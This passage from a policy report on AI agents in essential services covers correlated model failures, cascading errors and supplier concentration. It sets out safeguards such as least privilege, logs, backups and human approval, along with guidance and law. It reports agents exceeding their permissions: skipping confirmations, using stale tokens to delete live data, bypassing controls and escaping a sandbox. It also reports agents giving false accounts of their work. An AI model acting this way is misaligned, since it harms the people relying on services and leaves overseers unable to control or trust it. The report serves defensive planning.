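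*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges how researchers interpret such figures. Two students may both fail the hardest question in an exam without sharing a misconception. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.

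But correcting for question difficulty can also hide blind spots that the models share. Researchers can judge how hard a question is only by seeing which models get it wrong, so questions in a shared blind spot will look hard. Jo and colleagues found that the correlation almost vanished when they examined only OpenAI's models, although these models probably have much in common. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the current data can't settle whether shared blind spots or hard questions explain the correlation.

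A backup model that fails whenever the main one does is no help to a hospital, whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If the models share a flaw, a sufficiently different model might avoid it, but if the task is too hard for current AI, the hospital needs a person to do it.

#### Voting among programs

An old idea in engineering is to have several teams write the same program and take the majority result. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote software for a missile-defence problem, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

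Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Out of a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different tools and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

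Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because a single bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting works well against one bad program, but much less well against a mistake that most of the voters share.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. A second company's model is therefore worth having as a backup, but it provides less protection than it would if the models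 failed independently.

These tests give every model the same question, which rarely happens in practice. If two water companies use agents with the same weakness, the agents may fail months apart, as separate incidents. Agents that share a weakness fail at the same time when a single event triggers it in all of them, such as a storm, a change to a form they all use, or an update.

### Errors that spread from agent to agent

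Failures can also pass from one system to the next. A supermarket's forecasting agent might enter a wrong figure, its ordering agent might act on it, and the distributor's agent might then cancel a delivery. This could happen even if the three agents ran on unrelated models.

Research on this is quite new. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tests chains of two to seven agents by planting false statements in an early agent's output and tracking whether later agents correct them, repeat them or make them worse. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the results to predict how strongly an error will spread through the system. Its tests support using the method to rank systems by susceptibility. Such a ranking could help a company decide where to put a check, but it would not show how many errors to expect.

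The recorded incidents provide mixed evidence. In the Hugging Face breach, some agents followed another agent's lead while others refused. At Cincinnati, the second agent caught only part of the damage done by the first.

Agents may also cause trouble by all making the same reasonable choice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which AI agents choose carriers for companies with goods to move. On the first day, the agents' choices were extremely similar. Whether this lasted depended on how prices, capacity and customer ratings responded to their choices. In an emergency, the market may not have time to adjust, for example if every supermarket's agent tries to book the same lorries on the morning of a flood.

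The usual precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and sent the US stock market into a 15-minute plunge. A 2025 essay from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI uses the crash to argue that agents which behave well alone could still do harm together. At the time, no framework required or even enabled AI companies to test their agents against one another's. The comparison with 2010 is imperfect because the trading programs followed fixed rules at very high speed, while today's agents do tasks such as reading emails and filling in forms.

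### The case for large suppliers

Large suppliers have advantages. They can pay for security teams that work through the night, which a small water company can't. They can also repair a fault for every customer at once, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident. During the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft worked with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses on ways to speed up recovery.

Planting a single crop increases the risk that everything fails, and people often compare this to using the same algorithm for all decisions of one type. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan (2026) say this analogy alone shouldn't persuade anyone that the practice is bad. They doubt, for instance, that it makes people more likely to be shut out of every job or loan. However, their argument is about the fairness of decisions such as hiring. The comparison with crops seems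 much closer for outages and faulty updates.

The disagreement is partly about which failures matter most. The earlier example can be extended to show the choice, again with made-up numbers.

| Arrangement | Average failures a month | Odds that ten or more fail together | Odds that all 100 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared supplier | About 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Two suppliers with 50 customers each | About 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40,000 |
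| 100 separate local systems, each with a 3% risk | 3 | 1 in 1,100 | Practically zero |

Adding a second supplier doubles the chance of a large failure but makes a total one very rare. This is usually a good trade for an essential service, because the 50 companies still working can help the others. But the 1 in 40,000 chance of a total failure assumes that the suppliers fail independently. If half of one supplier's failures also affected the other, perhaps because both sell the same underlying model, the chance would be about 1 in 400.

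The local systems avoid mass failure but break down three times as often. A region that can easily send help to one town at a time might accept the more frequent breakdowns. If the local systems were also easier to attack, the large supplier could be the better choice. Real failure rates would help a region decide, but nobody appears to have published them for agents in essential services.

Individual customers are also poorly placed to make this choice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a group can be worse off when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than any alternative each of them has. A hospital that picks the most reliable supplier is acting sensibly, but if every hospital does the same, they all depend on one supplier. No single hospital gains much by choosing a worse product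 to increase diversity.

### Public alternatives

Governments can add diversity by paying for it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls for public investment in computing at university, national and international levels. This would cover basic services for online collaboration and computer clusters for running AI. It also recommends public research laboratories that are financially independent of industry.

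The mathematicians worried less about outages than about companies steering research towards problems that suit their products, and about universities with tight budgets having to accept unequal terms. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* quotes Jim Portegies, who led the project, as saying that commercial interest often sends work on AI proofs "behind closed doors". Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish the methods behind its AlphaProof system in a peer-reviewed journal.

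Public computing could still reduce dependence on a few suppliers. A university that runs a freely available model on its own machines can examine it, decide when to update it, and keep using it if the developer goes out of business. Hugging Face used such a model to analyse the July breach.

Public computing would only partly reduce this dependence. A public cluster that runs the same free model as everyone else will produce the same errors, and a single national cluster would itself be a shared supplier. Public bodies would also have to find skilled staff to keep their systems secure. Public computing is probably most useful as a backup that an organisation has already tested, so that essential work can continue when a commercial service fails or changes. Replacing the large suppliers altogether would be far more expensive and perhaps less safe.

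### Who gains and who pays

Developers earn fees from agents, and the organisations that deploy them hope to save time and money. Other people can also gain, such as a patient who gets an earlier appointment because an agent filled a gap in the clinic's diary. But the harm from a failure often falls on people who had no say in choosing the supplier.

The CrowdStrike outage gives some idea of how losses are divided. Parametrix (2024), which sells insurance services for cloud failures, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Health care companies had the largest share, at $1.9 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total, which would leave the companies to bear at least $4.3 billion. The estimate excludes losses to small firms and the time that patients and travellers lost.

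Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. Stempel reports in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that the airline puts its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss. The courts have yet to settle the dispute.

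A supplier that pays so little of the cost has less reason to spend money preventing the next failure, though it may still lose customers and be embarrassed publicly. CrowdStrike and Amazon tightened their procedures without waiting for a court ruling. Customers' own preparation matters too. Other airlines recovered faster than Delta, and Computer Weekly reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say Delta turned down their offers of help.

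Third parties have less protection than Delta, which could at least choose its security software and negotiate a contract. The Wikimedia Foundation had no contract with the companies whose bots strained its servers, and the drivers who came to collect their rental cars had probably never heard of PocketOS.

The same imbalance exists between countries. When a UN scientific panel published its first report on AI in July 2026, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the benefits go where institutions, skills and data already exist. He warned in the UN (2026) announcement that elsewhere AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". A clinic in such a place might use the same model as a large London hospital but have no engineer to notice when it changes and no second supplier.

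## Technical and operational safeguards

A clinic usually can't examine its supplier's model, but it can decide what an agent running on that model may do in the clinic's own systems. Safeguards do one or more of five jobs:

- prevent a harmful action
- limit how far the harm can spread
- reveal what the agent did
- reverse the damage
- keep the service running without the agent

The most dependable safeguards are built into software or procedures that the agent can't change. A written instruction is easy to give and may well work most of the time, but Helix at Cincinnati and the agent in Summer Yue's inbox both did what they had been told not to do.

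### Preventing an action

Least privilege is the most direct way to prevent an action. The university librarian's agent, for instance, only needs to read the archive's records and draft emails. If its account allows nothing else, a request to delete a record will fail whatever the model produces.

Short-lived credentials also limit how long an agent has access. The agent requests a token from a central service when it starts a task, instead of keeping a permanent key in a file. The token covers certain records and actions and expires after perhaps an hour. The archive should check these limits at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a system that checks permissions only at start-up may keep allowing actions that are no longer permitted.

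An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends a stronger kind, which works only if the program presenting it also proves that it holds a matching secret key. The agent at PocketOS found a token in an old file, but an agent that found the stronger kind this way could not use it without the key.

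These measures mostly take staff time. Staff have to work out which permissions each task requires, and an agent with too few will stop halfway. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that an agent's needs may change as it gathers information, which makes the minimum permissions hard to set in advance. Least privilege also can't prevent errors that an agent makes while using permissions it needs.

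Software can guard against some of these errors by holding a risky request until a person approves it from an account the agent can't use. The confirmation prompt at Cincinnati was much weaker because Helix could skip it by adding an option to the command.

### Limiting the reach

An organisation can also have agents work in a test system, where mistakes do little harm. A test system is a copy of the live one, ideally with its own servers, credentials and made-up data. It costs money to run and soon goes out of date. PocketOS had a test system, but the agent working in it found a token that also worked on live data.

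People sometimes believe that systems are separated when they are not. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, describes tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in an offline simulation. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's evaluation partner. Someone could have discovered this in a minute by trying to open a web page from one of the machines.

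An allowlist, which limits an agent to approved websites, would have been another barrier. But it makes an agent much less useful for web research, and the agent may be able to use an approved site to reach unapproved ones. The agents on Tencent's cloud reached Amap through a public security scanner.

#### Trial runs

Even a good test system may not reproduce the conditions that cause a failure. Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. In a trial run without write access, the agent reads live data but can only list the changes it would make. Staff then compare the list with what they would have done. The organisation pays for the agent and the staff at the same time, so trials tend to be short.

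A short trial can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. Suppose an agent completes 300 trial tasks without proposing anything harmful. If it really made harmful proposals in 1% of tasks, the chance of such a clean trial would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The true rate is therefore probably below 1%. But at a hospital group with 10,000 tasks a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 harmful actions daily. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean tasks. The calculation also assumes the agent will use the same model and do the same kind of work after the trial.

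#### Rate limits and revocation

A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. The Reddit user reported that the clean-up deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. A cap of 100 deletions a minute would have kept the loss to about 200. The limit has to count the files or records affected rather than requests, because PocketOS lost its whole database through one request. Rate limits also slow legitimate bulk work, such as a researcher downloading a large dataset.

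Staff can turn off an agent with revocable access by cancelling its credentials. This is easiest if the agent has its own account, since cancelling an employee's login would lock out the employee too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that specialists at a NIST workshop warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. Staff therefore need an up-to-date list of every credential the agent holds, though this list will omit any the agent has found or created for itself. Cancelling credentials also can't undo completed actions.

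### Revealing what happened

A log records what an agent did, when, and with whose authority. The system that received the agent's request, such as a database or email server, provides a more reliable record than the agent's own account, as the false reports by Ash and Helix show, provided that the agent can't edit that record. The log should identify the agent by its own name. If the agent uses an employee's login, the log will attribute its actions, such as deleting data, to that employee.

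Logs should include failed requests, because a series of refusals can show that an agent is looking for a way around a restriction. At Cincinnati, Helix met its first barrier three minutes after the social media thread arrived, and the principal investigator asked what it was installing 12 minutes after the thread arrived. An alert on that first failure would have warned him nine minutes earlier.

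Organisations can also plant decoys, known as canaries, such as a fake password that nobody has a reason to use. Any attempt to use it triggers an alert. A decoy costs almost nothing and produces few false alarms, but it catches only agents that happen to find it.

Storing AI agents' logs is usually cheap, but reviewing them takes expensive staff time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that these logs can be very long, repetitive and loosely structured. Logs may also contain private emails or patient data, which the organisation then has to protect.

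Even well-funded companies can overlook what their logs contain. According to TechRadar, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Logs also can't stop a fast error, and at PocketOS a log would have shown what had happened only after the database was gone.

### Reversing the damage

With delayed deletion, a system hides a deleted record but keeps it for a set period before erasing it. A server that deletes 10 gigabytes a day would need an extra 300 gigabytes of storage to keep deleted records for 30 days. The delay can also conflict with privacy, for example when a patient or research participant has asked for their data to be erased.

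The delay before deletion must be longer than the time it takes people to notice an error. Railway's 48 hours would probably have been enough for PocketOS, whose customers discovered the missing bookings the next morning. It would have been too short at Cincinnati, where the full review came three days after the incident. Delayed deletion also does not help recover overwritten data, as another Railway customer found, unless the system keeps earlier versions of each record.

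Backups can recover overwritten data if the agent can't reach them. The safest arrangement is for a separate backup system to log in to the live one and copy its data. The live system then holds no credentials for the backups, so an agent can't find any by searching its files.

Daily backups limit the loss to a day's work. Keeping several generations of backups helps when nobody notices a wrong entry for weeks, because the latest copies will contain the error too. The organisation also has to practise restoring its data, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

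Restoring a backup cannot unsend a message, so the nearest equivalent is to have a person review and send the agent's drafts, or to hold each message for a few minutes before sending it.

### Running without the agent

Some services can't stop while an agent is repaired. They need practised manual operation, which means that staff have recently done the agent's work themselves or returned it to conventional software. A clinic might print the next day's appointments every evening. A water company might run one shift each quarter with its agents switched off, affecting less than 2% of working days.

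Staff who have not practised a manual procedure may be unable to carry it out when it is needed. An organisation that has cut staff because agents do the work may also have too few people to take over. Manual work is slower even with enough trained staff, so managers need to decide in advance which tasks can wait.

### When human approval works

Almost every list of safeguards includes human approval. It works best when people are asked only rarely, about decisions they can judge, and it works worst when they have to review a constant stream of technical requests.

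The open-source maintainer who rejected malicious code from an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test is a good example of successful review. Maintainers can examine the proposed code itself, and they lose nothing by refusing it. In most open-source projects, proposed code is also added only if someone accepts it, so a maintainer who is busy or unsure can wait.

#### Volume and habit

BeyondTrust, an identity security company, found that coding agents sought to run about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request. At that rate, someone who gave an agent 30 requests a day and had to approve every command would see about 290 approval prompts. Spending ten seconds on each would take 48 minutes a day, and ten seconds is hardly enough to understand a complicated command.

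Most of those prompts would be for safe commands, so people learn that approving is the right answer. NIST calls the result "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack on phone logins in which a criminal sends repeated approval requests until the owner taps "yes".

The best experimental evidence is still Anthropic's test, in which people refused a dangerous command less often the more prompts they had already seen. Habit or tiredness could explain this. Expertise alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. The doctors tested by Biro and colleagues knew the subject well and had few messages to check, but they still sent many faulty drafts unedited.

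Adding a second approver helps less than one might expect. If two people each had a 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous command, the average in Anthropic's test, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one of them would refuse is:

1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25, or 25%

Three-quarters of dangerous commands would still go through. The share could be higher if each person assumed that the other had checked.

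Software that flags only suspicious commands can reduce the number of prompts, but false alarms may still get people into the habit of dismissing warnings without checking them. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and the software catches every dangerous command but also flags 1% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 commands, it would flag about 101, and only one would be dangerous. A person who had dismissed 50 false alarms might well dismiss the real one.

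#### Speed

If an agent's action needs human approval, software has to hold the action until a person responds. Requests form a queue when many agents ask at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

The system also needs a safe default for when nobody answers. For a deletion, the default should be to do nothing. Doing nothing could be dangerous for a pump, so it may be better to go back to the conventional controller.

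#### Better approvals

Several changes would make approval more useful:

- **Ask rarely.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting actions by their likely impact and how easily staff can reverse them. An agent could then read records and write drafts freely, but need approval to erase a database.
- **Show the effect.** A prompt that listed "live course platform, 2.5 years of homework" might have stopped Alexey Grigorev from approving the command that destroyed it.
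- **Cancel an approval if anything changes.** In Grigorev's case, software could have compared the old list with the new one and asked again.
- **Keep the decision away from the agent.** The agencies advise that the system's designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval. Helix treated a casual "continué" as permission to install software.

NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a series of actions in advance. The user can then make one careful decision instead of dozens of hurried ones, but only if software stops the agent when it departs from the plan. No experiment seems to have tested these changes together. Researchers could repeat Anthropic's test, give some people infrequent prompts that show the affected files, and measure how many more of the dangerous commands they refuse.

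### Which safeguards would have helped?

The four best-documented cases had different causes, so no single safeguard would have dealt with all of them. The answers in this table are judgements about what would probably have happened. In the Hugging Face case, some of the safeguards would have been OpenAI's responsibility.

| Safeguard | Cincinnati | PocketOS | Wikimedia | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
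| Least privilege | Yes: no right to install software | Yes: a token for web addresses only | Little: the pages were public | Partly: fewer systems within reach |
| Short-lived credentials | Little: Helix used its normal access | Yes: the old token would have expired | No: reading needed no credentials | Partly: less time to use stolen ones |
| Separate test system | Partly: a spare computer for new tools | Only with separate credentials | Unclear: the tasks may have needed the web | Yes, if OpenAI had sealed it properly |
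| Confirmation the agent can't skip | Yes | Possibly, if it showed that the data was live | No: far too many requests | Little: the agents were bypassing controls |
| Rate limits | No: only a few commands | No: a single request | Yes, unless traffic came from many addresses | Little: about three actions a minute |
| Logs and alerts | Yes: earlier notice of blocked attempts | Little: the deletion took nine seconds | Partly: better evidence of who ran the agents | Yes: alerts revealed the breach |
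| Delayed deletion | No: the registry was overwritten | Yes | No | No |
| Backup the agent can't reach | Yes: a copy of the registry | Yes: one saved the data | Little | Partly: clean copies for rebuilding |
| Revocable access | Little: "Stop" was enough | No: too late | Partly: the site could block addresses | Yes: it limited further use |
| Practised manual operation | Little | Partly: a printed list of bookings | No | Little |

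PocketOS had the most chances to avoid its loss. Narrower token permissions, a token expiry date or delayed deletion would each probably have prevented it, and all three are common in modern software. A recent backup that the agent could not access would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have greatly reduced the disruption to the rental firms that weekend.

The Wikimedia Foundation had far fewer options because it offers its pages to everyone. It can slow or block visitors, but strict limits would also affect the volunteers and researchers the site exists to serve. The companies that run agents can reduce this traffic more precisely, for example by capping the total number of requests their agents send to one site.

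Hugging Face could have made its systems harder to move around in and responded faster over the weekend. But the safeguards that would have prevented the breach were mostly under OpenAI's control. A victim can't rely on them because it usually doesn't know a test is taking place.

### Guidance on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They divide the risks of agents into five groups:

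- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Design and configuration:** the system around the agent is insecure, for instance because it doesn't separate one agent's environment from another's.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. One told to keep a system running might turn off security updates, because these require a restart.
- **Structure:** an error spreads through connected agents and tools.
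- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused the result.

The agencies' main measures include least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and a way to restore an earlier version of the agent. They also advise organisations to widen an agent's access gradually and to stop agents from changing their own permissions. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

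Their boldest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk work. They may expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks despite their advice.

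The advice is sensible, but a routine task can be high-risk if the agent doing it can reach something important. The agent at PocketOS was fixing a credential problem in a test environment, which many managers would have called low-risk. Organisations should therefore judge a task's risk by the worst thing the agent's access allows it to do.

The agencies list more than 100 measures without ranking them by cost or effectiveness. A small charity wouldn't know where to start, though a large bank could work through the list. Some of the measures are also weak on their own, such as giving an agent explicit "do-not-do" rules or having another agent check its work, and Cincinnati had tried versions of both.

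A useful safeguard is to ask whether a task needs doing at all before giving it to an agent. Dropping a pointless weekly report saves more time than having an agent write it, and avoids the risk of the agent behaving unexpectedly.

### Guidance on operational technology

AI agents that directly control pumps and signals need stricter rules. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the setting, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

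CISA and its partners state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They accept a wider role for simpler predictive models, such as those that check sensor data for early signs of a fault. Language models mostly belong in the business network, where they may work on data copied from the plant.

One recommended safeguard is for a plant to send its data out to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. If a language model misreads a tank level, it can produce a bad recommendation but can't open a valve. The drawbacks are that the data may arrive late and staff have to make any changes themselves. This separation doesn't protect office records such as repair requests.

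The agencies also want operators to set limits beyond which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. These checks would help when a plant's screens wrongly show normal readings.

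Operators should also ask suppliers where a product's AI model runs and whether they can switch the AI off. A small water company may have little power to insist on this, but it can choose not to buy the product.

The guidance includes a worked example, an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example lists only one risk, that staff might replace a part too early. Missing a failure is surely more dangerous, especially if the company has cut its regular inspections. An operator who copies the example should add that risk.

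### NIST's work on agent standards

NIST writes technical standards and guidance that many organisations outside the US government also follow. Its work on agents is well under way, but much remains to be done.

In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a broader programme that began in February 2026 and promotes industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity.

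The most practical safeguards so far concern identity. On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. A guide with worked examples is still to come.

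These principles should help organisations control their own agents, but they will do less to protect a library from agents that others operate. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though NIST may extend it later.

NIST has also worked with CISA and the US National Security Agency on what to do when an agent goes wrong. Their ten voluntary practices of 16 October are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. (The title of the document calls AI "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use.)

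The agencies advise these organisations to expect agents to find and exploit gaps. After an incident, the organisations should rebuild the affected systems from clean copies and check that the new controls would have caught the problem, for example by replaying the agent's actions. OpenAI might have contained its agents sooner if it had followed such advice before July.

The Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the document is not written for victims. By the executive's count, four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but the objection is largely fair. The practices ask AI companies to notify the people affected and share timelines with them, which would have helped Hugging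 Face, but they give a university little guidance on what to do before it is notified.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to handling security incidents and may add a section on malfunctions and unintended actions. Participants in the workshop behind the plan warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond.

### What small research bodies can afford

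A small laboratory or preprint server may have one part-time technician and no security staff. It can't watch logs around the clock or build its own identity system, but the most valuable safeguards are fairly cheap. At Cincinnati, a restriction on administrator commands was the barrier that finally held, and every common operating system includes this feature for free.

A sensible order would be:

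1. Make a daily backup in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials, and practise restoring it every few months.
2. Give the agent its own account, without administrator rights and with write access only where its task needs it.
3. Search the computers it can reach for old passwords and keys, and cancel them.
4. Let it draft emails but not send them.
5. Keep a printed page that explains how to switch the agent off and whom to call.

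Setting this up might take a technician a few days and add a modest monthly bill for storage. A laboratory that can't manage even the backup should limit its agents to read-only access.

More advanced measures make sense only if many laboratories share them. A university's computing department could offer ready-made agent accounts with narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and logs stored on a separate system. This would spread the cost, although a mistake in the shared set-up would affect every laboratory that used it.

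Small public sites also have to prepare for uninvited agents. They can limit requests from each visitor and block searches that put an unusually heavy load on the server. They could also offer popular data as a single downloadable file. This might have spared the US Department of Education's site much of its traffic from agents, if the agents had found the file.

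## Legal duties, notification and liability

A laboratory that takes every precaution on that list can still lose its service because of an agent it did not know about. Whether anyone had a duty to prevent the loss, report it or pay for it depends on laws that mostly predate the wide use of agents. These laws usually base duties on a system's purpose or on the organisation that runs it, so the same agent can be subject to strict rules in one job and almost none in another.

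### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic, running critical digital infrastructure, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or would endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure.

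The provider (the company that puts such a system on the market) must assess the system's risks, test and document it, and build in logging and a means of human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. The duties were therefore not in force during any of the incidents described so far.

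An office agent would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules even after they take effect. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and its preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. Software sold for tidying up maintenance records is hard to fit into that description, even if it closes a repair request for a faulty chlorine sensor. A lawyer could still argue that the agent's failure endangered people's health, which is part of the definition of a safety component. If the water company connected the same agent to the plant's safety alarms, the use could become high-risk, and the company would then take on the provider's duties.

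The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It includes software that dispatches ambulances but not a clinic's appointment system or a supermarket's ordering software. Rail and aviation equipment come mainly under their own safety laws.

### Rules for essential services

The EU's cybersecurity rules come closer to covering office agents. The NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and food to manage risks to all the networks and computers they use to provide their services. This includes keeping backups and checking their suppliers' security. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, and the definition doesn't require an attacker. A hospital whose own agent deleted its appointment list might therefore have to report the deletion.

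NIS2 covers research bodies unevenly. It includes organisations that mainly do applied research for commercial use, but lets governments decide whether to include universities. A preprint server run by a small charity would usually fall outside it.

A companion directive on the resilience of critical entities aims to keep essential services running, whatever the threat. It gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations it covers. An organisation notified that month has until April 2027 to assess its risks and until May 2027 to put protective measures in place.

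Both directives put duties on the organisation providing the service. A water company may have to report that a stranger's agent disrupted its systems, even if the agent's operator has no duty to tell the water company anything.

### The United States

The United States appears to have no federal law that sets general safety duties for AI agents. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that OpenAI and other developers have accepted a nonbinding White House framework that includes independent audits. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) argues that the 2026 incidents show the need for mandatory audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

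Some US states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". Most categories of incident involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so an agent that broke into a company without hurting anyone might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

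A 2022 federal law, CIRCIA, requires critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency had postponed that rule to May 2026. CIRCIA defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority". This would probably cover an outside agent that broke in, but it fits poorly when a company's own agent deletes records it had permission to delete.

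### Who has to tell whom

Developers of the most capable models have separate deadlines under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
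|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month | National authority or response team |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, but 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 days for serious harm | EU AI Office and national authorities |
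| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State authorities |
| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours | CISA |

Every report in the table goes to a public authority. Privacy laws in Europe and the US can require an organisation to tell people whose personal data it has exposed, but a library whose catalogue crashed has no similar right to be told.

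Some failures also fit none of the categories. The Next Web cites the dormant German wiki where OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Somebody had to clean up the site, but this was neither a serious cybersecurity breach nor a serious harm.

The Brandt School's *The AI Agent that Escaped the Sandbox* argues that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is "undeniably a serious incident" that should trigger a report. That standard is sensible, but it doesn't match Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems on the market. The agents at Hugging Face were running on experimental models during an internal test, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. A rule based on the Brandt School's proposed test would close much of this gap. The test considers whether code ran outside the evaluator's organisation, whether credentials were stolen, and whether the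 victim heard about it in time.

### How third parties found out in 2026

Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. OpenAI notified most of them after it began searching its old records. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses nearly 7,000 specialised processors and costs over half a million dollars a day. AI systems narrow down the results in three rounds before people examine them.

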